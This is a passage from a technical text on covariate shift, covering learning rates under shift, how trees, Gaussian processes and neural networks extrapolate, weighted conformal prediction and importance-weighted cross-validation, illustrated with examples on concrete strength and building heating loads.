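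In the Pareto example, k should therefore grow as n^(3/7) to do well on the source and as n^(1/5) to do well on the target. With a million points, and again ignoring constants, that is about 370 neighbours for the source and 16 for the target. In the dense part of the source, averaging over 370 neighbours reduces noise and adds little bias. In the tail, those neighbours are so far away that their average has a large bias.

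Choosing k by validation score therefore gives a value that is too large for the target. With that k, the bound on test error falls as n^(−1/7) instead of the n^(−1/5) achieved with the k that suits the target. For functions as difficult as these bounds allow, and with enough data, the model with the smaller k has a worse validation score but better test performance.

### What target labels add

Labelled target points are far more useful than source points in this example. The target's index on itself is 1/2, so training on m target points alone gives an excess error of about m^(−1/2). Setting this equal to the source rate, n^(−1/4), gives n = m², so 1,000 target points reduce the error about as much as a million source points. Using both samples gives only the better of the two rates.

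In other cases, Zamolodtchikov finds that the two samples together achieve a faster rate than either alone. This can happen when one of the two indices is above 2β/(2β+d) and the other is below it. Suppose both distributions are exponential, with the target's mean twice the source's, and d = β = 1. With a million source points and 10,000 target points, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem gives an excess error of about 0.0010 from the source alone, 0.0022 from the target alone and 0.0005 from both. The source points cover the common inputs densely, and the target points extend further into the tail.

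### Why earlier measures become infinite

Earlier theory compared the source and target probabilities of small balls around each input. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, define a transfer exponent, written κ here, as the smallest number for which some constant C > 0 satisfies

P(B(x, r)) ≥ C·Q(B(x, r))·(r/Δ)^κ

for essentially every target input x and every radius r up to Δ, the diameter of the input space. B(x, r) is the ball of radius r around x. In contrast to γ*, a high κ means poor coverage. It is 0 if the density ratio is bounded. If the target is uniform on [−1, 1] and the source density falls to zero as |x|^a at the centre, κ = a. If part of the target lies outside the source's support, κ is infinite and source data have almost no effect on the rate.

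The definition requires a single constant C to work at every input. This is reasonable on a bounded space, which Kpotufe and Martinet assume, but it fails in the Pareto example. Far from the origin, the target probability of a ball of radius 1 is about x²/3 times its source probability, and this ratio grows without limit. No finite κ satisfies the inequality, so the theory would predict almost no benefit from source data, although the test error falls as n^(−1/4).

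In *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression*, Pathak, Ma and Wainwright (2022) integrate a ratio of ball probabilities at a given radius instead of requiring a bound at every input. On bounded spaces, this gives sharper rates than the transfer exponent. But Zamolodtchikov and Hang point out that this measure also becomes infinite when the target has the heavier tail. In the Pareto example, the source probability of a ball falls as x^(−4) while the target density falls only as x^(−2), so the reciprocal of the source probability has an infinite average over the target. The transfer function avoids this by allowing powers of p(X) small enough to keep the average finite.

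The newer theory's local mass condition excludes source densities that fall smoothly to zero within a bounded range, although the transfer exponent handles them. Zamolodtchikov discusses a result by Zhou and Yang for this case, with a uniform target on [0, 1] and a source density proportional to a power of x. If that power is x³ and β = 1, then γ* = 1/3, but the rate is n^(−1/2), which is faster than the index alone would suggest. This is probably because the sparse region is narrow. A function with a limited slope cannot change much across it, so source points just outside the region still help predict values inside it.

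Viel (2026), in *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer*, uses a related measure that also covers Gaussian distributions. Viel estimates a single average over the target, such as the target risk of a fixed model, which is easier than learning f everywhere. The method takes unlabelled target inputs, gives each one the loss of its nearest labelled source point, and averages the results. Errors at individual inputs partly cancel, so a single neighbour is enough. Viel's main conditions are that E_Q[w] is finite and, in Zamolodtchikov's terms, that γ* is at least 1/2. The Pareto example violates both, so the thin tail that makes f hard to learn also makes it hard to estimate how well a model has learned f.

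### Models that use distant data

These slow rates apply when we know only that f is bounded and does not change too abruptly. In that case, only nearby points help estimate f at a given point. If f has more structure, data from the dense region can also help determine its values in the sparse region.

The clearest case is a parametric model of the correct form. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, in *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, give the exact excess error of least-squares linear regression when the true relation is linear and the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero. With d inputs and n training points, it is

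σ²/(n − d − 1) · tr(Σ_T Σ_S⁻¹),

where Σ_S and Σ_T are the covariance matrices of the source and target inputs and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If there is one input and its variance is nine times as large in the target, the excess test error is nine times the excess validation error at every sample size. A hundredfold increase in data cuts both about 100-fold. (The multiplier can still be infinite for other distributions. The Pareto target above has infinite variance, so even a small error in the slope would produce an infinite mean squared error.)

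This advantage depends on the model having the right form. The linear sepsis model from *Covariate shift* had the wrong form, so more data from the same source would only have made the estimate of its misleading slope more precise.

#### Dependence on few features

Some functions depend on only a few of the inputs, in which case thin coverage of the others may not matter. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove this for classifiers. They consider rules that use at most k of N features and assume that one of these rules is exactly right. Let V be the VC dimension of the rules on any k features, which is the size of the largest set of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Up to a logarithmic factor, the number of training examples needed for a target error of ε is

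(V + k log N) / (r·ε).

The number r measures how well the source covers the target, and is a lower bound on the ratio of source probability to target probability for any event with target probability at least ε. The source and target need to overlap only on the features that the true rule or the learned rule uses, and they can differ in any way on the rest. Searching through many irrelevant features requires little extra data, because the amount needed depends on N only through its logarithm.

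In the concrete example, if age is one of the features used, r is 0.02/0.40 = 0.05, and the guarantee requires about 20 times as many examples as it would without a shift. If neither rule uses age, and the ingredients have the same distribution in both groups, then r = 1 and the lack of old specimens doesn't increase the number of examples needed.

The overlap must include the features that the learned rule uses, because a model can learn to use a feature unrelated to the answer. Aaronson and colleagues describe a classifier of cats and dogs whose training images all have a red top-left pixel. A rule that gives the right answer when that pixel is red and the opposite answer when it is yellow gets perfect training and validation scores. If the pixel is yellow in every target image, the rule gets all of them wrong. Restricting the learner to rules with fewer features would exclude this one,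 but ordinary neural network training has no such restriction.

The guarantee also becomes much weaker if no sparse rule is exactly right. Target error is then at most (opt + λ)/r + ε, where, across all rules in the class, opt is the lowest source error and λ is the lowest sum of source and target error. If the best rule gets 1% of source examples wrong, λ is also at least 1%, so with r = 0.05 the bound is at least 40%.

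A function may also depend on a few combinations of features, such as the logarithm of the water-to-cement ratio, rather than on a few individual features. Aaronson and colleagues extend their result to functions that depend only on a low-dimensional linear subspace of the inputs. The source and target then need to overlap only within the subspace that the true and learned rules depend on.

#### Target data near a manifold

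A shift can also be less serious than one would expect from the density ratio if the target inputs have low-dimensional structure. One person's handwritten digits, for example, vary in far fewer ways than a large collection of images does, so they may lie near a manifold (a smooth curved surface with few dimensions) inside the much larger space that the source covers. If they lie exactly on the manifold, the density ratio does not exist, because the manifold has zero probability under the source, but source points close to the manifold are still informative.

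Wang, Deb and Mukherjee (2025), in *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds*, calculate how informative source points are about the target. If the source has D dimensions and the target lies on a d-dimensional manifold, n source points are about as informative as n^((2β+d)/(2β+D)) target points, where β is the smoothness of the function being estimated. With β = 1, d = 1 and D = 4, a million source points are about as informative as 1,000 target points. The same formula applies if the target inputs are only close to the manifold, within a distance that shrinks as the samples grow.

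The result requires a positive source density around the target inputs, so it does not help with a region where source data are rare. With source data alone, the rate is still n^(−2β/(2β+D)), the ordinary rate for D dimensions. The target's simple structure makes learning possible despite the infinite density ratio, but source data are no more informative than they would be without a shift.

#### Overparameterised models

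Modern neural networks often have more parameters than training examples. Tripuraneni and colleagues find that, in a simplified network, this does not leave predictions in sparse regions largely to chance. Their random-feature model passes the inputs through a hidden layer with fixed random weights and fits only the output layer. They calculate its error as the number of input variables, the number of training points and the width of the hidden layer all grow in proportion.

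A shift is called hard if the test data have relatively more of their variance in directions where the source data vary little. Once the hidden layer has more units than there are training points, widening it never increases the gap between test error and source error. The test error is also an exact linear function of the source error as the width changes, with a slope of at least 1 for a hard shift. Any drop in source error therefore comes with at least as large a drop in test error, so a precise enough validation score on source data ranks these models correctly.

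The result assumes that the inputs are Gaussian, that their total variance is the same in the source and the target, that the fit uses no regularisation, and that the models being compared differ only in width. It also assumes that the true function is linear, so training points from anywhere help to determine its values everywhere, whereas in the Pareto example each part of the tail needs its own data. Among models with fewer hidden units than training points, Tripuraneni and colleagues find that the relation between source and test error is clearly curved.

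## What models predict beyond their data

Where the source has no data at all, a model still makes predictions, and they depend mainly on the type of model. Lawal and colleagues show this with a dataset of simulated buildings. The output is a building's heating load in kWh/m², which rises with its glazing area. They trained models on buildings with up to 25% glazing and predicted the load at 40%, where the observed average was 25.4. Two models built from decision trees predicted 22.8, an ensemble of five neural networks predicted 24.5, and a Gaussian process predicted 21.9. (The figures come from a single training run.)

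The load rises with glazing throughout the training data, but only the neural networks continued the rise.

### Trees, Gaussian processes and ReLU networks

A decision tree divides the input space with yes-or-no questions, such as whether glazing exceeds 17%, and predicts one value for each region, called a leaf. Beyond the last split, every input falls into the outermost leaf and gets the same prediction. Random forests and boosted trees combine decision trees, so their predictions become constant too. The tree models predict 22.8 at 40% glazing, the value they learned at 25%. A constant prediction is right if the output levels off where the data end.

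A Gaussian process starts from a prior, which is a mean and a variance for the unknown function before any data. Its kernel determines how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. A stationary kernel depends only on how far apart the inputs are, and with the usual choices the correlation falls to zero as they move apart. With one noiseless training point whose output is y, the prediction at distance r is

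m + k(r)·(y − m), with variance s²·(1 − k(r)²),

where m is the prior mean, s² the prior variance and k(r) the correlation. Close to the training point, k(r) is nearly 1 and the prediction is nearly y. Far away, k(r) is nearly 0 and only the prior is left. The same happens with many training points, which is why the prediction for heavily glazed buildings turned back towards the average load. This is right when the output far from the data varies around the same average as before. Even when the predicted mean is wrong, the variance grows with distance, so a wide enough interval may still contain the true value.

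Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which outputs max(0, a·x + b). Along a straight line from the origin, a·x + b changes sign at most once. Far enough out, each unit in the first layer therefore either outputs zero or changes linearly. The same then holds for the later layers, so the whole network becomes linear along that line.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the networks' predictions become close to linear almost as soon as the inputs leave the training range. When they fitted straight lines to the predictions there, R² (the share of variance explained) was always above 0.99. They also proved that, for very wide two-layer networks, the slope approaches a constant, with an error proportional to 1/t at distance t from the origin.

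The networks in their experiments therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They extrapolated linear functions only when the training data extended in every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when some inputs were always positive in training or one input never varied. Ordinary linear regression needs less variety in its training data because it has fewer ways to fit the same points.

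Suppose the strength of concrete rises as 12·ln(age) MPa, and the training data stop at 28 days. Beyond 28 days, a model that becomes constant predicts no further rise, while a model that continues the slope at 28 days predicts a rise of 0.43 MPa per day.

| Age | True rise after 28 days | Constant prediction | Straight-line prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 14 MPa | 0 | 27 MPa |
| 365 days | 31 MPa | 0 | 144 MPa |

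At 90 days, the two predictions are about equally wrong, in opposite directions. At a year, the constant is 31 MPa too low and the straight line is 114 MPa too high. A straight line can be more accurate than a constant just beyond the data and much less accurate further out.

This may explain a result that is surprising given the building example. Averaged across all seven of Lawal and colleagues' datasets, the lowest errors beyond the source data came from tree-based methods, at 18% to 19% of the output's range. The ensemble of neural networks had an error of 36%, and another neural network had 39%.

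### Deep networks that drift towards a constant

Deep networks for images and text often behave differently. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions tend to approach the constant that minimises the average training loss. For a classifier, this constant is the frequency of each class in the training data, so the classifier becomes less confident on unfamiliar inputs. For a model trained on squared error, it is the average output in the training data.

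The researchers tested this on eight datasets with three loss functions. To measure how unfamiliar the test inputs were, they trained a simple classifier to tell them apart from the training inputs. The easier this was, the closer the network's predictions generally were to the best constant. (For one dataset of product reviews, they kept only test examples that the model got wrong, which may have exaggerated the effect.)

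Training concentrates a network's weights on the few directions in which the internal representations of training examples vary. An unfamiliar input often produces a representation that lies mostly outside those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mainly on the bias terms, which are the constants that each layer adds. When Kang and colleagues set the representation at a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best constant prediction.

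This is compatible with the straight lines that Xu and colleagues found when they moved inputs ever further out in a fixed direction. Rotating or blurring an image changes its direction in the input space without making it much larger, and the network may respond only weakly to the new direction.

The drift has exceptions. Adversarial images, which an attacker alters to mislead the network, moved predictions away from the constant. Random black and white pixels in photographs of faces had the same effect on a model that estimates age. The model predicted higher ages as the noise increased, possibly because it treated rough texture as wrinkles.

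When a model's predictions drift toward a constant on unfamiliar inputs, the drift is useful if that constant is a safe answer. Kang and colleagues gave a model 1 point for naming the right class out of ten, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A guess made without looking at the image earns −3.5 on average, so abstaining is better. A network trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as images became noisier, while an ordinary classifier never abstained. The two earned similar rewards on images like those in training. In contrast, the average strength of young concrete would be a poor prediction for old concrete, and it would be unsafe to use in a design that assumes the material is weak.

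### What makes extrapolation possible

Extrapolation works when the model's assumptions about the function remain true beyond the data. In the example about concrete, someone who knows how concrete hardens can replace age with its logarithm. This makes the true relation a straight line, so a model that extends straight lines predicts correctly at every age.

Xu and colleagues studied the same idea in graph neural networks, which process objects and the connections between them. An algorithm can find the shortest paths on a road map by repeatedly adding the length of a road and taking the minimum over the alternatives. If the minimum is built into the neural network, the network only has to learn the addition, which is linear, and it can then predict well on graphs larger than any in training. A network without the built-in minimum can still approximate it within the training range, so a validation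 score from that range gives little reason to prefer the version that extrapolates.

A general-purpose model can also learn to continue trends. *TabularMath* (2026) tests this with tables generated from school mathematics problems, in which some answers lie beyond the range of the training answers. The best of the nine methods tested, a pretrained neural network for tables called TabPFN v2.5, had a median R² of 0.76 on those answers, compared with 0.999 on a random split, but only 7.8% of its answers were correct. Its R² exceeded 0.8 on 42 of the 100 families of problems, but its accuracy was below 20% on 33 of those 42. The tree ensembles, which cannot predict above the largest training answer, followed the trends much less well and got at most 0.2% of the answers right.

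An engineer can add information from outside the source data. Lawal and colleagues mention a small number of labelled measurements from the target, and physical constraints, such as that strength never falls with age or that it levels off at a known limit.

### Is all high-dimensional prediction extrapolation?

Some researchers define extrapolation as prediction outside the convex hull of the training points, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that, by this definition, almost every prediction with more than 100 input variables is an extrapolation.

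In high dimensions, a new point usually lies outside the convex hull of the training data. If points are drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball, a new point is likely to lie inside the hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points, which is about 10 trillion for 100 dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues reduced ImageNet images to 30 randomly chosen dimensions and found that only 22% of test images were inside the hull of a million training images. In 30 dimensions of a trained network's internal representation, the share was 1%.

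In high dimensions, even a new point from the training distribution will usually fall outside the convex hull of the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that this is because most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape is near its boundary. If there are more inputs than observations, a new point will almost always fall outside the hull, and *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that checking whether it does is then useless.

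One reply is that images vary along far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) accepts the geometric result but argues that networks may still interpolate on a lower-dimensional manifold. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) traces a similar view to Chollet (2019) and describes networks as unfolding the manifold until they can predict from nearby examples. Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. Even if the data lie on a single winding curve, new points still mostly fall outside the convex hull of the training data, because the result depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the curve. Their result does not rule out interpolation along the curve.

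When choosing a model, the relevant boundary is the source's support, not the hull of the training data. A fresh validation image may lie outside the hull of the training images, but the validation score still estimates the source risk because the image comes from the source distribution. The score is uninformative about target data outside the source's support, even if they lie inside the hull. For example, if a source contains concrete up to 7 days old and concrete over 90 days old, a 28-day specimen can lie inside the hull but at an age for which there are no data. Balestriero and colleagues themselves conclude that lying inside or outside the hull does not indicate how well a model will generalise.

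### Twelve methods under three degrees of shift

Lawal and colleagues designed their benchmark to separate regions with little data from regions with none. They compared 12 methods for producing 95% prediction intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time. The methods included Gaussian processes, neural networks, tree models and four conformal methods. A conformal method sets aside some source data for calibration and adjusts the width of its intervals until they contain the required share of the calibration outputs. This guarantees the intended coverage on new data that are exchangeable with the calibration data, for example when both are random draws from the same distribution.

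For each of seven datasets, the team measured performance without a shift, under a gentle shift that left some source data throughout the target's range, and under a hard shift. They trained with five random seeds and tuned every method on source data only. The last column of the table shows the ratio of prediction error under the hard shift to error on held-out source data, for the median method of the 11 that always gave an interval.

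| Dataset | Source under the hard shift | Target under the hard shift | Growth in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Up to 28 days old | Over 28 days old | 3.6 |
| Buildings | Up to 25% glazing | 40% glazing | 5.6 |
| Power plant | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% of hours | 1.4 |
| Yacht | Lower speeds | Higher speeds | 70 |
| Naval turbine | Up to 21 knots | 24–27 knots | 14 |
| Jet engines | One type of fault | That fault and a new one | 1.4 |
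| Air quality | Before December | December onwards | 2 |

The first five hard shifts require extrapolation. The last two are conditional shifts, in which the inputs overlap.

Without a shift, every conformal method had interval coverage of at least 94.6% on every dataset. Under the gentle shift, average coverage ranged from 81% to 95% across the 12 methods, and for most methods, coverage in the worst subgroup was 5 to 10 percentage points below the average. Under the hard shift, coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always gave an interval.

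Interval coverage depended more on the type of hard shift than on the method, averaging 46% on the five extrapolation datasets and 81% on the two with conditional shifts. No tree-based interval contained the true value on the yacht data, where resistance rises steeply with speed, and 2% to 4% of tree-based intervals contained it on the buildings data. Calibration could not correct this because it used errors from a region where the trees' predictions were accurate.

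Interval coverage usually fell more where error grew more, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 77 combinations of method and dataset. The ensemble of networks gave wider intervals where its errors were larger (median rank correlation 0.65), but the intervals did not widen enough, and their average coverage was only 60%.

Earlier validation on the air-quality data gave little indication of how far coverage could fall. For the four methods the team followed month by month, intervals covered 93% to 97% of held-out readings from before December. From December to March, the Gaussian process's monthly coverage was only 69% to 74%.

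Even without a shift, validation data can be too similar to the training data. The jet-engine dataset contains many readings from each engine. Calibrating on random readings instead of whole engines lowered interval coverage on new engines by 2 to 6 points. The model had already trained on other readings from the same engines, so the calibration errors were too small.

### Why tuning stopped helping

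When Lawal and colleagues tuned each method, they scored its intervals by their average width and added a penalty for each miss, equal to 40 times the distance from the true value to the interval.

The rank correlation between validation gains and test gains was 0.33 without a shift, 0.40 under the gentle shift and 0.04 under the hard shift. The tuned model beat the default in 59%, 58% and 49% of cases respectively. So validation still helped under the gentle shift, where coverage was sparse. Under the hard shift, where coverage was absent in most of the datasets, selecting models by validation score did no better than chance.

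Several Gaussian process kernels can fit the source data well, since every input there has neighbours, even if the kernels imply different behaviour far from the data. Tuning mostly replaced the default kernel with Matérn kernels, which assume a rougher function. On the naval data, the default kernel produced intervals about twice as wide as the entire range of the output. These always contained the true value but were too wide to be useful.

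Tuning changed the kernel of the conformal Gaussian process. On the naval data, this reduced interval coverage from 100% to 54% and made the score 419% worse. On the buildings data, the same change raised coverage from 25% to 72% and improved the score by 60%. The new kernel scored better in source validation in both cases, but there was no way to tell from the source data that it would help on one target and hurt on the other. For most methods, the median effect of tuning under the hard shift was zero, but the median doesn't reflect large gains and losses like these.

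The three correlations are less certain than they look. Each uses 280 pairs of gains, from eight methods, seven datasets and five seeds, and these pairs are not independent. If the five seeds added no independent information, each correlation would effectively rest on only 56 pairs. The difference between 0.40 and 0.04 would then be about twice its standard error, and the difference between 0.33 and 0.04 about one and a half times. The correlation under the hard shift also pools five cases of extrapolation with two conditional shifts. All three correlations concern intervals rather than accuracy.

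The study is a preprint that used small training sets, few settings for each method, one cut-off per dataset and one strength of gentle shift. But the explanation for the hard-shift result does not depend on the exact correlations, because source validation cannot measure losses outside the source's support.

### Intervals that abstain

The twelfth method, weighted conformal prediction, could return an uninformative interval. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method, which weights each calibration error by the density ratio w so that calibration points resembling the target count for more. If w is known and the source's support includes the target's, this weighting restores the intended interval coverage under covariate shift.

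Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90% intervals contained the true value for an average of 90.2% of test points without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting by the known density ratio raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%. But coverage varied more from split to split than it did without a shift, because the weights reduced the effective sample size.

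Pournaderi (2026) quantifies this loss of precision in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*. With m calibration points, the error in interval coverage shrinks as 1/√m exactly when E_S[w²] is finite, however large the largest weight is. Precision is then roughly that of m/E_S[w²] unweighted points, the effective sample size. Precision also depends on where the misses fall. If the target points outside a 95% interval have three times the average density ratio, the variance is nearly three times the value calculated from the effective sample size.

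No method can entirely remove this loss of precision. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) proves a lower bound that attributes it to the shift itself. In the Pareto example from the section on learning rates, E_S[w²] is infinite. For such tails, Pournaderi's result gives an error that shrinks only as m^(−1/3), provided that the size of prediction errors becomes unrelated to w far into the tail. Making interval coverage ten times as precise would then take 1,000 times as many calibration points, rather than 100.

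Abstention follows from how the method treats the new point. Its error is unknown, so the method counts it as infinite and gives it the weight w(x). A 95% interval is finite only if the calibration points hold at least 95% of the total weight:

w(x) ≤ Σw / 19.

With equal weights, this requires 19 calibration points. In the earlier example with two old specimens in every 100, an old specimen had a weight of 30, and the weights of 100 calibration specimens added up to 100. Since 30 is more than 100/19, the interval for an old specimen is infinite. It becomes finite only with about 570 calibration specimens. Lawal and colleagues count an infinite interval as an abstention.

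The same condition explains the link with effective sample size. The average of w over target inputs is E_T[w] = E_S[w²], while Σw is about n for n calibration points. The average target point therefore has a weight of about E_S[w²]/n relative to Σw, which is 1/ESS. When the effective sample size is near 19, a typical target point is close to the limit. The benchmark results under the gentle shift agree with this:

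| Dataset | Gentle shift: ESS | Gentle shift: abstained | Hard shift: ESS | Hard shift: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 7 | 76% | 10 | 100% |
| Buildings | 12 | 54% | 47 | 100% |
| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 60 | 97% |
| Air quality | 125 | 0% | 33 | 68% |
| Naval turbine | 130 | 0% | 86 | 100% |
| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 46 | 95% |
| Jet engines | 203 | 1% | 367 | 37% |

These weights were estimates from a classifier that separated source inputs from target inputs. To check whether estimation errors caused the abstentions, the team repeated the gentle-shift test using the exact weights, which it knew for six datasets. The method abstained on 28% of points, compared with 26% with the estimated weights, so more calibration data near the target would have helped, but better estimates would not.

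The effective sample size is no longer a reliable guide under the hard shift because it leaves out the new point's weight, which can be very large outside the source's support. On the naval data, the effective sample size was 86, but the method abstained on every target point. Across the five extrapolation datasets, it abstained on an average of 98% of points.

The method did not always detect missing coverage. On the concrete data, it gave finite intervals for about 3% of the old specimens, or eight per run, and only 67% of these intervals contained the true strength. The classifier that estimates the weights also has to extrapolate, and it can give an old specimen an ordinary weight.

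Conditional shifts, in which the relation between inputs and output changes, are harder to detect because the inputs may still resemble the training data. The method made predictions for 63% of the jet-engine points and 32% of the air-quality points. Its intervals contained the true values for 97% and 95% of those points, respectively, but weighting the inputs cannot guarantee such coverage under a conditional shift.

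## Reweighting the validation score

Weighted conformal prediction uses the density ratio to correct the width of an interval. A developer can use the same ratio to correct a validation score by weighting each held-out loss according to how common that kind of input is in the target.

### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Sugiyama and colleagues proposed importance-weighted cross-validation in 2007. The developer first estimates w(x) from the source inputs and some unlabelled target inputs. As in ordinary cross-validation, the developer then splits the labelled source data into parts, trains each candidate on all but one part, computes its losses on the part left out, and repeats this for every part. The developer multiplies each held-out loss by w at that input, averages the results for each candidate, and selects the candidate with the lowest average.

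In the earlier example, old concrete makes up 2% of the source and 40% of the target. A mistake on an old specimen therefore gets a weight of 0.40/0.02 = 20, and a mistake on a young one gets a weight of 0.60/0.98 ≈ 0.61.

The weighted score is unbiased if the developer knows w and the source's support includes the target's. Let f_j be the model trained without example j. Because example j played no part in training f_j, the earlier identity R_T(f) = E_S[w·ℓ_f] applies to it:

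E[w(x_j)·ℓ(f_j(x_j), y_j)] = R_T(f_j).

The proof holds for any loss function, model and training method. A small bias remains because each f_j is trained on slightly fewer examples than the final model. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) still presents the method as the remedy for the bias of cross-validation under covariate shift.

Sugiyama and colleagues tested weighted cross-validation on a simulated regression problem, fitting straight lines to 150 noisy points on a curve. The source inputs had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the target inputs had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The candidates differed in how strongly training favoured source points that resembled the target. Over 1,000 repetitions, the candidates chosen by ordinary cross-validation had an average squared error of 0.356 on the target, compared with 0.077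 for those chosen by weighted cross-validation. The best candidate in each repetition averaged 0.069, and noise alone accounts for about 0.063. In a simulated classification problem with 500 source points, weighting cut the error from 13.2% to 10.8%, and the best possible choice gave 9.0%.

Their test on real data was less decisive. A brain-computer interface classifies a person's intended movements from electrical activity on the scalp, and these signals change from one session to the next. The researchers trained on one session, estimated the weights from unlabelled data in the first half of a later session, and tested on the second half. Across 14 datasets from five people, weighted cross-validation gave a lower error than ordinary cross-validation in three and the same error in the other 11. The three gains were between 0.6 and 1.3 percentage points, on test sets of 112 examples, where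 one example changes the error by 0.9 points. There was also little room for improvement, since in six of the 14 datasets no candidate beat unweighted training.

### The variance of a weighted score

An unbiased score can still be too noisy to use, as Sugiyama and colleagues themselves warned. Kouw, Krijthe and Loog (2017), in *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias*, give the variance for a fixed model and n held-out source points:

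Var = (E_S[w²·ℓ²] − R_T²)/n.

The variance of the weighted score depends on the squares of the weights, so a few large weights can dominate it. If the loss is never above 1, the variance is at most E_S[w²]/n, so the second moment E_S[w²] is the main measure of how noisy the score can be.

In the concrete example, E_S[w²] = 0.02 × 20² + 0.98 × 0.61² ≈ 8.4, so a validation set of 500 specimens has an effective sample size of about 60. The new model's weighted error has the correct expected value, 22.8%, but its standard error is 8.5 percentage points. The old model's weighted error has an expected value of 14.0% and a standard error of 5.7 points. The developer needs to detect a difference of 8.8 points between the two models.

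Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, turn the second moment into a guarantee. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and no weight exceeds M. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the target risk exceeds the weighted score by at most

2M·ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2·E_S[w²]·ln(1/δ)/n).

A bound that covers a choice among N candidates uses ln(N/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). With M = 20, 500 specimens and δ = 0.05, the margin for a single model is 40 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points would take about 22,000 specimens. The bound is conservative, but the error does depend on the second moment of the weights. Cortes and colleagues also prove that if a set of models includes one that is always wrong, the largest error across the set is at least √((E_S[w²] − 1)/(4n)) with some constant probability.

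Weights often have no upper limit, even when the source and target are almost identical. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two Gaussians with the same variance and means only 0.05 apart. Their density ratio is unbounded, but the huge weights occur only where both distributions have little probability, so the second moment is finite and barely above 1. Cortes and colleagues prove a guarantee that needs only a finite second moment, although its margin shrinks more slowly, as n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2).

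### The Gaussian case

If one input is Gaussian in both distributions, the second moment has an exact formula. Let the source have variance σ² and the target variance s², both with mean zero. Then

E_S[w²] = ∫ p_T(x)²/p_S(x) dx ∝ ∫ exp(−x²/s² + x²/(2σ²)) dx.

The integral is finite only if 1/s² > 1/(2σ²), which means s² < 2σ². The target's variance must be less than twice the source's. If the means also differ by δ, the same condition applies, and completing the square gives

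E_S[w²] = σ²/(s·√(2σ² − s²)) · exp(δ²/(2σ² − s²)).

When the means are equal, the second moment of the weights is only 1.15 if the target's variance is 1.5 times the source's, but it rises to 7.1 at 1.99 times and is infinite at 2 times. From that point on, the weighted score still approaches the target risk as data are added, but the usual standard error no longer describes its accuracy.

Shifts in the mean can be just as damaging. With equal variances, a mean shift of δ gives a second moment of e^(δ²/σ²), which is 2.7 for a shift of one standard deviation and about 8,100 for a shift of three. At three standard deviations, 20,000 source points are equivalent to about 2.5 target points. Small shifts in many independent inputs have a similar effect because their second moments multiply. A shift of half a standard deviation in each input gives a second moment of 1.28 for one input, 12 for ten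 and 148 for twenty.

In the regression simulation of Sugiyama and colleagues, the formula gives about 15, so the 150 source points had an effective sample size of only about 10. Selection by weighted cross-validation still worked well because the candidates' errors ranged from about 0.07 to several times that, differences large enough to detect even with a noisy score.

Cortes and colleagues tested source distributions on both sides of the variance limit. They chose among straight-line classifiers by weighted error, and the source and target were each a mixture of two Gaussians. When the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, just above the limit of 0.71, the error fell quickly with more data. At 0.3 times, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points, because a few extreme points received nearly all the weight.

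### Comparing two models on the same specimens

A developer who only needs to choose between two models can score both on the same specimens and average the weighted difference in their losses. Specimens that both models get right, or both get wrong, then contribute nothing. The formula above gives the variance if ℓ is replaced with the difference between the two losses, and R_T with the difference between the two risks.

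With 500 specimens, the difference between the old and new models' scores would have a standard error of 10.2 points if the models were scored on separate samples. Scoring them on the same specimens reduces this to 8.7 points if their mistakes are independent, and to 6.3 points if their mistakes overlap as much as possible. The true difference of 8.8 points is therefore 1 to 1.4 standard errors. Reaching two standard errors would take 1,000 to 2,000 specimens. Pairing doesn't help more because almost all the variance comes from old specimens on which the models disagree, and there are few old specimens.

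Even so, weighting the validation score makes the comparison much better. If mistakes are independent, the weighted score favours the right model in about 84% of samples of 500 specimens, compared with about 21% for the unweighted score.

The noise matters more when there are many candidates. Suppose 20 models all have the new model's error rates, make mistakes independently, and share a validation set with 10 old specimens. The best will get only one or two old specimens wrong, and its weighted error will be about 12%, although its true error is 22.8%.

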